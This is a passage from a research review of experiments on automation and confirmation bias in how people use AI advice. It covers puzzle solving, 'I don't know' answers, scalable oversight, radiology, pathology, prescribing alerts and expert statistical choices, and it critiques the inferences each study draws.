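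The measure does not fully support these labels. A participant who read the justification, worked through it and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, although surrender is defined as involving minimal scrutiny. The assistant's wrong answers were also the ones that people tend to reach unaided. Participants without the assistant got 54% of the problems wrong, so many of those who "followed" a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm. This is still a substantial effect, and because participants were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not, it shows that wrong advice led people into errors they would otherwise have avoided.

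Consulting the assistant was still reasonable. If it was right half of the time, people with access to it averaged about 51% accuracy, some five points better than without it. In a summary of the research, Wharton Executive Education (2026) repeats a much broader claim by Shaw and Nave, that AI is now as influential in decision making as intuition and deliberation. Seven puzzles with known answers are too narrow a basis for that claim.

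Participants with access to the assistant were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for those without it. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked for a rating after every problem, confidence was about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong. Greater confidence in a wrong answer can be a sign of confirmation bias, but these results do not show that people searched for support for the answer. They had received it with reasons, from a source they may have had grounds to trust.

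### Time pressure, reward and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. The deadline did not make them rely on the assistant more, as it should have if people follow it mainly to save effort. With the deadline, participants consulted it on 49.9% of problems, against 53.9% with unlimited time, and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, against 74.6%.

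The deadline reduced accuracy by about 13 or 14 points, with or without the assistant. Combining all three experiments, Shaw and Nave report that time pressure about tripled the odds of surrender relative to offloading, but the range of uncertainty runs from almost no change to a nearly tenfold increase. The odds rose partly because people in a hurry less often found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Shaw and Nave scored a problem as wrong if time ran out. On the separating test, this experiment gives little support to either family.

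In the third and more informative experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

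This is what the effort account predicts, but Shaw and Nave always gave the reward and the feedback together. The reward makes checking more worthwhile. Feedback reveals that the assistant makes mistakes, which would change the behaviour even of someone already trying hard. Separating the two effects would require an experiment with the reward alone.

The table also shows that, with reward and feedback, people solved 64.2% of problems without the assistant and 63.3% of the problems where they could use it. Motivated people therefore gained nothing on average from an assistant that was wrong half the time, whereas unmotivated people gained about seven percentage points. The comparison is rough because each participant solved only one problem without the assistant, but it suggests that the assistant mostly replaced effort people could have made themselves.

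Differences between people point to both families of bias. Across the experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test, and those who enjoy effortful thinking, were less likely to adopt a wrong answer and more likely to override it correctly, which fits simplification. With each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correctly overriding it were more than four times as high. This looks more like a belief about the system shaping what people do with its answers, though believing an assistant is reliable is also a good reason to check it less.

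### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Participants in both of these tasks were asked to answer every question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They chose details that are seldom described in writing, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong, but participants did not know this or which model they were consulting.

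In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with stored answers, all of them wrong. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%.

The other three experiments added financial stakes for some participants, who gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In the groups without these stakes, participants got 27.5% of the questions right when they had no AI advice and 9.2% when they had it. Those with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers that people would have given on their own.

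The second experiment also measured confidence. Without AI or stakes, participants rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence matched their performance well. With AI they rated it at 76 and got 10% right.

Financial stakes helped somewhat. In the third experiment, participants who had money at stake and saw a reminder of the payment rule on every question asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without stakes. They answered 16% of the questions correctly instead of 11%, and declined to answer 8% instead of 2%. But people with the same stakes and no AI declined 41%. At these average rates, someone with AI would lose 36 cents over the six questions, someone without it would lose 3 cents, and someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

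Saving effort explains this result less well than it first appears to. Marcoccia and colleagues counted a blank box as declining, so skipping the question took the least effort, yet people with AI skipped least often. Instead, they did the extra work of requesting advice and typing an answer. In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared without a request, and declining still fell about as much as before, from 35% to 1% when there were no stakes.

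Belief in the advice explains more. With these stakes, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above one half, and participants with AI rated their confidence at 74. They were right to answer given what they believed, but their belief was mistaken, like that of the overconfident reader in the theory of checking. This mistake does not amount to a verification bias, because most participants probably had no prior opinion about the turtle, and no one recorded whether they looked for support. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trust the AI, find it easier to commit once an answer is available, or are swayed by its fluency. Participants' response to the stakes suggests that effort or caution plays some part.

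Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was almost always wrong. When advice is usually right, people may stop saying "I don't know" because they have learned something from it. Wrong advice ruled out that explanation, so the experiment could show that having an answer available is enough to make people commit to one, and that this can lead them to get fewer answers right.

But the same design can't show that people were unreasonable to listen to the AI. Participants' experience of AI comes from outside the experiment, and it may well have been good. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried newer models on the same questions, the models were often right on all but the hardest. Nothing on the screen contradicted the advice, so participants had little except memory to check it against. Because hardly any of the advice was good, the experiments also can't measure underreliance or how well people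 tell good advice from bad. Any participant who ignored the AI, for whatever reason, would have done better. It also remains untested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

### Rare diseases and a lopsided system

Another shortcut is to ignore how common something is. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the example of a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, then out of 1,000 women the test flags 8 with cancer and 99 without it. About 7% of those with a positive result have cancer, but doctors often give a far higher figure.

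Von Felten and colleagues studied what happens when people who neglect base rates use a system with a similar fault. They asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant made a diagnosis, saw the system's, and then made a final decision. One version of the system was trained on balanced data. The other tended to suggest dengue too often because it was trained on data with too many dengue cases, as might be collected during an outbreak.

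Participants answered before they saw the advice, so the researchers could measure reliance more precisely than they could from a single response. They looked only at cases where the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right. The appropriate response was to switch if the advice was right and to keep the first answer if it was wrong. Cases where the two agreed don't show whether people relied on the advice, because they might have given the same final answer without it.

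The unbalanced system disrupted people's ability to rely on it appropriately, while their reliance on the balanced system improved over time. Von Felten and colleagues also found that the imbalance and base-rate neglect reinforced each other. A system that keeps suggesting a rare disease can therefore do more harm than its error rate indicates if its users already tend to forget that the disease is rare.

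The evidence that people neglected the base rates is weaker. Von Felten and colleagues inferred neglect from how often participants named each disease before seeing advice, expecting roughly equal numbers if participants ignored the base rates. But with 46 participants, a failure to find a difference may only mean that the sample was too small. After registering their plan, the researchers also added an analysis of how judgements changed from one case to the next.

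The separating test is inconclusive here because the experiment varied neither the effort of checking nor the reward for accuracy. Base-rate neglect is a simplification bias by definition, but learning from a bad source might produce much the same pattern. Someone who repeatedly sees the system suggest dengue may come to believe that dengue is common among these patients and judge later patients accordingly.

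### Disliking AI and following it anyway

Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with a less favourable view of AI accepted fewer incorrect figures, rejected more correct ones, and were more accurate overall.

The gain in accuracy is partly due to the task. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so a tendency to reject suggestions was bound to improve accuracy. If the system were right nine times out of ten, most extra rejections could be of correct suggestions, and the sceptics might well do worse. Only 1,230 of the participants had taken the survey, and the rest performed like those who viewed AI more favourably. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so some other trait of sceptical people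 may explain the result.

Musso and Kappes (2023) ran two experiments on investing to test whether people's attitudes to human and AI advisers affect how they use advice. They asked people which kind of adviser they would prefer, then had them play an investment game for real money with advice from one or the other. The first experiment had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds. Musso explains in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that they ran the experiments because advice can improve poor financial judgements, but people who prefer human advisers might ignore good advice from a machine.

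The news outlet Ракурс reports in *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей* (roughly, "dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people") that the perceived usefulness of AI's advice influenced people's decisions more than their dislike of AI did. This seems to contradict Beck and colleagues' result.

The two results are compatible if liking a system differs from believing it. An investor may resent taking advice from a machine and still think it is good at picking investments. Beck and colleagues' questions about attitudes may have captured some of both. Shaw and Nave asked specifically about trust, and participants who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. The task may also matter. A reviewer with a table can check whether the suggestion is right, so a sceptical reviewer can act on their doubts. An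 investor can't look up next month's returns to check the advice, and disliking the adviser doesn't help them make a better forecast.

People can also rate an adviser favourably without being influenced by it. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Their donations did not differ between the three conditions. Trust may have had so little effect because there is no correct amount to donate that an adviser could know better.

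Beck and colleagues' regression gives some evidence that the attitude effect is a verification bias rather than a simplification bias. The effect remained when they held constant the time people spent on the task, so those who liked AI did not miss errors merely because they hurried. This points towards a difference in how they read the evidence. However, time is only a rough measure of effort, since two people can look at a table for 50 seconds while only one of them checks the row label.

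## Laboratory experiments on confirming what is already believed

Someone judging a recommendation may hold on to the belief that the system's answer is right, or to the view of the case they formed before seeing it. People who believe the system's answer interpret the evidence in its favour, which leads to overreliance. Those who hold on to their own first view find fault with a recommendation that contradicts it, which leads to underreliance.

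The two beliefs favour the same answer only when the system agrees with the person. If the system and the person are both wrong, their agreement can entrench the mistake, as Emely Rosbach and colleagues found among pathologists. To tell which belief influenced a judgement, an experimenter has to ask people for their view before showing them the recommendation.

### Researching an answer one has already seen

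Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report one such experiment in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight is research into how people could check AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into the invented language Lojban, so most participants had little knowledge to draw on.

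Participants first moved a slider to show how probable they thought each answer was. They then read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and moved the slider again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using a chatbot, and moved the slider a third time. The model was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

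Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose when they read it and again after they had done their research. This happened even when the answer was wrong, although by the end their confidence had risen less for wrong answers than for right ones. About half of the participants also had research guidelines written by the model. This group got 73% of the questions right, and the others got 74%. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75%, so some 16 hours of research per person did no better than blind acceptance.

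Participants' accounts suggest why they still believed a wrong answer after researching it. Many became more confident because they had found nothing against it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Finding no objection is good evidence only if the search would probably have turned one up had the answer been wrong. A layperson reading about surgery for 20 minutes may not recognise an objection when they read one.

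Laziness is a less likely explanation here than in the experiments on saving effort. The last 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, on top of a fixed $17.50 per question, and could research for longer. Few took the extra time, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose. On the separating test, this is some evidence against simplification, though participants may also have lacked the knowledge to do better.

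### How much of the rise was reasonable?

A person who has no idea of the answer, and then hears one from a source that is right three times in four, should be about 75% confident in it, so the first rise in confidence is not a sign of bias.

The second rise is harder to defend. A reader who weighs the evidence correctly should become less confident on average across the cases in which the system is wrong, although support for a wrong answer can reasonably raise confidence in a single case. In the earlier example of a search for a supporting passage, both readers start at 75% confidence. When the answer is wrong, the Bayesian reader's average confidence falls to 66%, while the confirming reader's rises to 85%. When the answer is right, the confirming reader's rises to 91%. Recchia and colleagues found the confirming reader's pattern, in which confidence rose in both cases but rose less when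 the answer was wrong.

The same pattern could have other explanations. One participant, unable to follow a legal question, reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided" because AI is usually right. This person had learned nothing from the research and deferred to the model only afterwards, though they could have done so before starting. If many participants were too cautious on the second slider and corrected this on the third, their confidence would rise even if their reading was not biased.

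The pages participants searched may also have been misleading. To calculate how far their confidence should fall, participants needed to know how often wrong answers come with apparent support, and they had no way to know this. GPT-4 learned from similar text, so the same pages may have led both it and the participants to wrong answers. If so, even a fair-minded reader could have grown more confident in some of the twelve wrong answers.

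A group that researched the questions without seeing the model's answer would show how much the material alone misleads people. All 106 participants in the main study saw the answer. The extended version of the paper adds ten people who worked without it, but Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random. These ten people got 73% right, almost exactly the same as the others. This suggests that seeing the model's answer made little difference to average accuracy, but ten people are too few to be sure, and groups with the same average can make different mistakes.

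The ten people's scores varied widely. Two got 90% and 88% right, better than all 106 people in the main study, and two got only 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among people who saw the model's answer without guidelines. If those people had each had an independent 74% chance on every question, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller spread suggests that they got largely the same questions right and wrong, as they would if most of them ended up with the model's answer. Seeing the answer may therefore have helped weak researchers and held back good ones.

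### Guidelines and opposing arguments

The model wrote the guidelines, six questions per answer, to help people check its work. They did not improve accuracy. People with guidelines shifted their confidence less towards the model's right answers than people without them, but just as much towards its wrong ones.

The poor quality of the guidelines was part of the problem. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to assess the guidelines for the twelve wrong answers, and the experts thought only 39% were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. Even among guidelines the model had marked as high priority, the share was 55%.

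One of the Lojban questions came with a weak guideline. The task was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. The guidelines included looking up both words, which was sensible, but also checking whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both options began with those words, so this second check could hardly favour either, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A reader who finds that the opening is translated correctly may still feel that the model's answer has passed a test.

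In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried showing people arguments for both sides. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four questions from the same fields, after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older model, for about seven minutes per question. When the researchers asked the model directly, it answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

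| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People who chatted with the model | 69% |
| People who read both arguments, then chatted | 73% |

People without the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone, but people with them did not. However, when Recchia and colleagues compared the two groups directly, the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy.

The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. On average, the chat multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 3, compared with 5 among people who had not read the arguments. Those who had read them were also right more often when the model was wrong. This agrees with Oeberst and Imhoff's view that considering the other side weakens belief-consistent processing. But because the model was usually right, the people who trusted it more gave probabilities that were closer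 to the truth overall.

The gain in cases where the model was wrong also needs some caution, because the comparison was exploratory and the model sometimes changed its answer. The model counted as wrong if the answer it gave the researchers beforehand was incorrect. Participants answered correctly in 72 of these 192 cases, but in 20 of those 72 the model's replies during the chat supported the right answer. In another 40, participants led the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both, which is much closer to catching an error.

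An earlier result was more hopeful. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model did better on difficult questions than either unaided people or the model alone, and suggested that this was partly because participants cross-examined the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the conversations, all about general-knowledge exam questions, and found signs of a simpler explanation. Participants who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest when participants sent none.

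Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew the answers to and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone having to spot a mistake in the model's reasoning, so long as each can correctly answer some questions the other can't. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

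We can't tell from the message counts whether people did this, because hard questions are likely to lead to both longer conversations and wrong answers. The strategy also doesn't explain Bowman and colleagues' other result, on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. People using the model again did better than people or the model alone, but the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

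### Holding on to one's own first view

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when a system contradicts a view they have already stated. Their 81 participants each read eight short descriptions of patients, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation and decided again. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that half agreed with the participant's choice and half contradicted it. Each participant heard a human-like voice for four cases and a mechanical one for the other four, but the type of voice made no significant difference.

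Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the system contradicted it and in 1.2% when the system agreed. Agreement gives nobody a reason to change, so anyone who gives advice any weight will change more often after a contradiction. The difference therefore does not show bias, although Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had predicted it as a sign of confirmation bias. People strongly attached to their first view would seldom change in either case. Switching in nearly half of the contradicted cases looks more like deference to the system, and Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that deference alone could explain the figures.

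The researchers base their conclusion mainly on confidence, which rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. They argue that someone equally sensitive to both kinds of advice would have lost about as much confidence as they gained. But many participants switched diagnoses after a contradiction, so their second confidence rating was for a different diagnosis than their first.

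A Bayesian reader could show the same asymmetry. Suppose the reader gives their first choice a probability of 50% and the other two diagnoses 25% each, and the adviser is right 60% of the time, with its errors split equally between the two wrong diagnoses. If the adviser agrees, the reader's confidence should rise to 75%. If it names one of the other diagnoses, the probability of that diagnosis should rise to 50% and the first choice should fall to 33%. The reader should then switch, with the same 50% confidence they had in their first choice.

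Among people who kept their diagnosis after the adviser contradicted it, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that confidence fell by 0.36 points, still much less than it rose after agreement. This is better evidence of attachment to a first view, but the comparison is uneven. The people most impressed by the adviser switched when contradicted, so they are missing from the contradiction group but remain in the agreement group. Asking everyone how confident they still were in their first diagnosis would have avoided this problem.

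Participants also took longer to decide after a contradiction, 6.0 seconds on average against 2.7, but they had something to weigh up only in those cases. The researchers were not medical experts and did not judge whether any diagnosis was correct, so the experiment can't show whether people changed their minds too often or too rarely.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a stronger test from 2020 by Andreas Kappes and colleagues, in which participants could adjust a bet on their own judgement after seeing a partner's. They took account of how strong the partner's opinion was when the partner agreed with them, but not when the partner disagreed. A Bayesian would use the strength of the opinion in both cases, so this asymmetry is good evidence of a verification bias. However, the advice came from another person, not an automated system.

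People who reject advice do not always dismiss it completely. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld published in August 2026. Their 440 participants each had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. Participants then predicted how much the other player had given in return for the conversation alone, and saw what they believed was an AI's estimate, which the researchers had set above or below their prediction.

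Confidence fell after participants received advice, and it fell more among those who rejected the advice. People who kept their diagnosis in the previous experiment also became less confident. Someone can therefore keep an answer while becoming less sure of it, and an experimenter who records only the final answer would miss this. But every participant received advice, so some of the drop may have come from being asked to think again rather than from the advice itself.

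Keeping their original judgement was also sensible for some people. Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide. Because the advice was arbitrary, ignoring it was not a mistake, so the experiment doesn't measure underreliance.

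*AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes research in which people made too little use of advisers, especially the best ones, even when they knew how good the adviser was. They seemed to accept that the adviser knew more on average, "but not in this particular case". This could come from attachment to their own view, but it also resembles base-rate neglect, so the result could equally belong with the simplification biases.

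### Advice that fits a stereotype

A belief about a group of people can lead to either overreliance or underreliance on a system, depending on what it recommends. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc used the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, in which participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance.

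In the first experiment, the prediction contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed it came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The algorithm did not influence participants more than the expert did, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias. However, they tested whether people prefer algorithms to experts. Participants might have given too much weight to both, which would still be automation bias as defined here.

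The second experiment found the same and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert did not significantly affect the result, so this tendency is not specific to automated advice. It fits the definition of verification bias well, because participants gave the same prediction more weight when it matched an existing belief.

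A third experiment, with civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the effect may instead be less general than it appeared in the second experiment.

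A later test in a different setting gives little support to selective adherence. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates to interview. The jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and names and memberships on the candidates' résumés indicated their race. Some participants saw simulated AI recommendations that matched common stereotypes, for example by favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and candidates of other races for low-status ones. Other participants saw recommendations that reversed these preferences.

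Participants' choices closely followed the recommendations, whether they matched the stereotypes or went against them. If people followed advice selectively, the matching recommendations should have influenced them more. With a biased system, participants chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time, whereas without AI they chose White and other candidates at similar rates. In exploratory analyses, neither participants' stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on a test of unconscious associations altered the effect.

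Differences between the two sets of experiments could explain the disagreement. Wilson and colleagues deliberately gave the candidates similar qualifications, so following the system was a convenient way to choose between near equals. In the experiments on teachers, participants also saw evidence that contradicted the prediction and had to decide which to believe, and a stereotype can more easily influence that kind of decision. The participants who chose candidates without AI also showed no racial preference, so there may have been little stereotyping for a recommendation to confirm.

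The order of the tasks also affected people's choices, which complicates this explanation. People who took the test of unconscious associations before choosing candidates were up to 13% more likely to pick candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job than people who took it afterwards. They may have been correcting for the stereotype's influence, or they may have guessed what the experiment was about and chosen against the stereotype.

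## Experiments with professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far knew little about the subject they were judging. Professionals should do better, because someone who knows the field can check a recommendation faster (a lower k, in the earlier notation) and is more likely to recognise a mistake (a higher r). But professionals also have firmer opinions to defend, and they may have learned from years with a reliable system that checking seldom finds a mistake.

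### Radiologists and invented suggestions

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image had a suggested rating next to it, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

The least and most experienced radiologists performed almost equally well when the automated suggestion was right, giving the correct rating 79.7% and 82.3% of the time. When it was wrong, the rates fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, so even the most experienced misrated more than half of the cases.

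A rough calculation separates how often the radiologists followed the suggestions from how good they were on their own. Suppose a radiologist adopts the suggestion in a fraction f of cases, whatever it is, and otherwise judges alone with accuracy a. Then

correct when the suggestion is right = f + (1 − f) · a

correct when the suggestion is wrong = (1 − f) · a

so f is the difference between the two rates. This gives an f of 60% and an a of 49% for the least experienced, and 37% and 72% for the most experienced. On these figures experience helped twice over, because the experienced radiologists adopted fewer suggestions and judged better when they didn't. The calculation assumes that the cases with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. Only unaided readings of the same images could confirm that.

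The beginners' deference also looks more sensible when the correct suggestions are counted. If the reported rates hold for the last 40 cases, in which 70% of the suggestions were right, the least experienced were correct about 62% of the time overall and the most experienced about 71%. A beginner who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, but would have caught none of the twelve wrong ones. As with the laypeople who researched GPT-4's answers, blind acceptance would have been hard to beat on accuracy alone.

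Dratsch and colleagues made wrong suggestions common so that they could study how radiologists respond to them. Their figures therefore can't show how much harm a working system does. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI in diagnosis and concluded that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or weakly designed ones. Randomised trials of working systems, including a large Swedish trial of mammography screening, found better detection.

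### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Counting takes too long, so they judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues had 28 trained experts make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. The experts worked against a timer for half of the images in each round.

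That paper deals with confirmation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports on automation bias and anchoring, with the same task and the same numbers of experts and images. The two papers therefore look like separate analyses of one experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

| Bias | What the researchers measured | Result | With a timer |
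|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | How often a correct estimate gave way to a wrong one after inaccurate advice | About 7% | No more frequent, but the wrong estimates were further from the truth |
| Anchoring | The weight of the system's estimate in the final one, compared with the expert's own earlier estimate | Nearly equal, with the expert's own slightly ahead | The system's weight rose |
| Confirmation bias | Whether experts kept closer to the system's estimate when it resembled their own mistaken one | They did | The link weakened |

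The first measure is the strictest because it counts only cases that the expert had already answered correctly. The 7% rate is in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert may give a different number when looking at the same image two weeks later, even without AI. No group repeated the task without AI to check for this.

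Anchoring is harder to establish. Researchers commonly measure the pull of advice as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40%, hears 60% from the system and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the system's, and took the clearly positive weight on the system's estimate as evidence of anchoring. They also note that a weight of one half is generally rational when advice is well meant and independent, and that people usually give advice a weight of only about 30%. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. The experts' near-equal weighting of the two estimates shows that the AI influenced them, but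 it is also about what a sensible person would choose.

Even the extra weight experts gave the system under time pressure need not reflect bias. The timer made their unaided estimates worse, so they had good reason to rely more on the system.

The experts followed the system more closely, and felt more confident, when its estimate matched their earlier one. This result relates to what Rosbach and colleagues call false confirmation, in which a person and a system make the same mistake and their agreement entrenches it. Some of the closeness would arise without bias, since an expert whose first estimate was near the system's would probably give a similar estimate again. The rise in confidence could also be reasonable if the expert and the system don't tend to make mistakes on the same images.

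Suppose an expert and a system each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so an answer they share is right 94% of the time. If they always fail on the same cases, they always agree, and a shared answer is right only 80% of the time, so their agreement adds nothing. The expert has no way of knowing which situation they are in.

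False confirmation may account for many errors. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals used AI to judge the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong judgement that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Most of these errors would probably have happened without AI too, since the professionals had already made them, but they lost a chance to correct them.

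The timer increased reliance on the system, which fits simplification, but weakened the verification bias of favouring advice that agreed with one's own view. Rosbach and colleagues had expected that bias to grow stronger. The weakening would make sense if people need time to build a case for what they already believe, as Simon and Read's network account implies. Another possible explanation is that people in a hurry follow the system whatever it suggests, so its agreement with them matters less.

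### Checking prescriptions

Neither of these experiments recorded whether the doctors checked anything. Lyell and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, did record it, with 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree. (They were not yet practising, but students at that stage have typically had training in safe prescribing.)

The students prescribed medicines for fictitious patients in a simulated computer system. In each scenario, one of the requested medicines was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the system correctly warned about it, and in others the alerts were switched off. In the rest, the system gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a harmless one, so a student could make both an omission and a commission error. The students could open a drug reference at any point.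 The researchers had told them that the alerts could be wrong and that the reference took precedence.

Students who opened the reference spent 34% of their time in it when there were no alerts, 18% when the alerts were correct and 27% when they were wrong. Every student worked in all three conditions, in random order, so the alerts very probably caused the drop. (Part of it may be arithmetic, because dealing with an alert also takes time and so lowers the share left for reading.)

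Students who made mistakes had spent less of their time reading the reference. Those who missed the dangerous medicine had spent 25% of their time in it, compared with 28% for those who caught it. When the alerts were wrong, those who obeyed the false alarm had spent 24%, compared with 30% for those who did not. The differences are modest, and nobody assigned students to read more or less, so a careless student might both skip the reference and misread the patient's notes. Still, reading about a medicine probably helps reveal that it is dangerous.

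The students were also less likely to open the page on the dangerous medicine when the alerts missed it than when the alerts were off. When the system correctly warned of the medicine, they opened the page about as often as they did without alerts. They seem to have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the medicine was safe.

Saving effort explains much of this. Students spent 34% of their time in the reference in the simpler scenarios, which had three medicines, and 20% in the harder ones, which had eight. Based on the median time for each kind of scenario, that is roughly 55 and 63 seconds, so they spent hardly any longer checking more than twice as many medicines. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that students who made omission errors experienced less mental strain than the others, so overload was probably not the cause.

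But effort does not explain why some students looked and still got it wrong. Of those who opened the page on the medicine behind a false alarm, 46% obeyed the alarm, although the page contradicted it. They may have skimmed the page, not understood it, or read it with the alarm already in mind, and it is impossible to tell which from a log of page views.

### Choices with no wrong answer

Unlike these tasks, much expert work has no right answer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions, analysed data for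 a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate an advisory programme's effect on farms' productivity and recommend expanding or ending it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the final recommendation and the four technical choices participants faced on the way to it. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could adjust for differences in level between farms or compare changes over time. They also had to decide whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. Both options were defensible each time. For each participant, a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured, but the participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*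 (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

On the four technical choices, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with scripted diagnoses, but it shows that many of the experts were not firmly committed to their first view.

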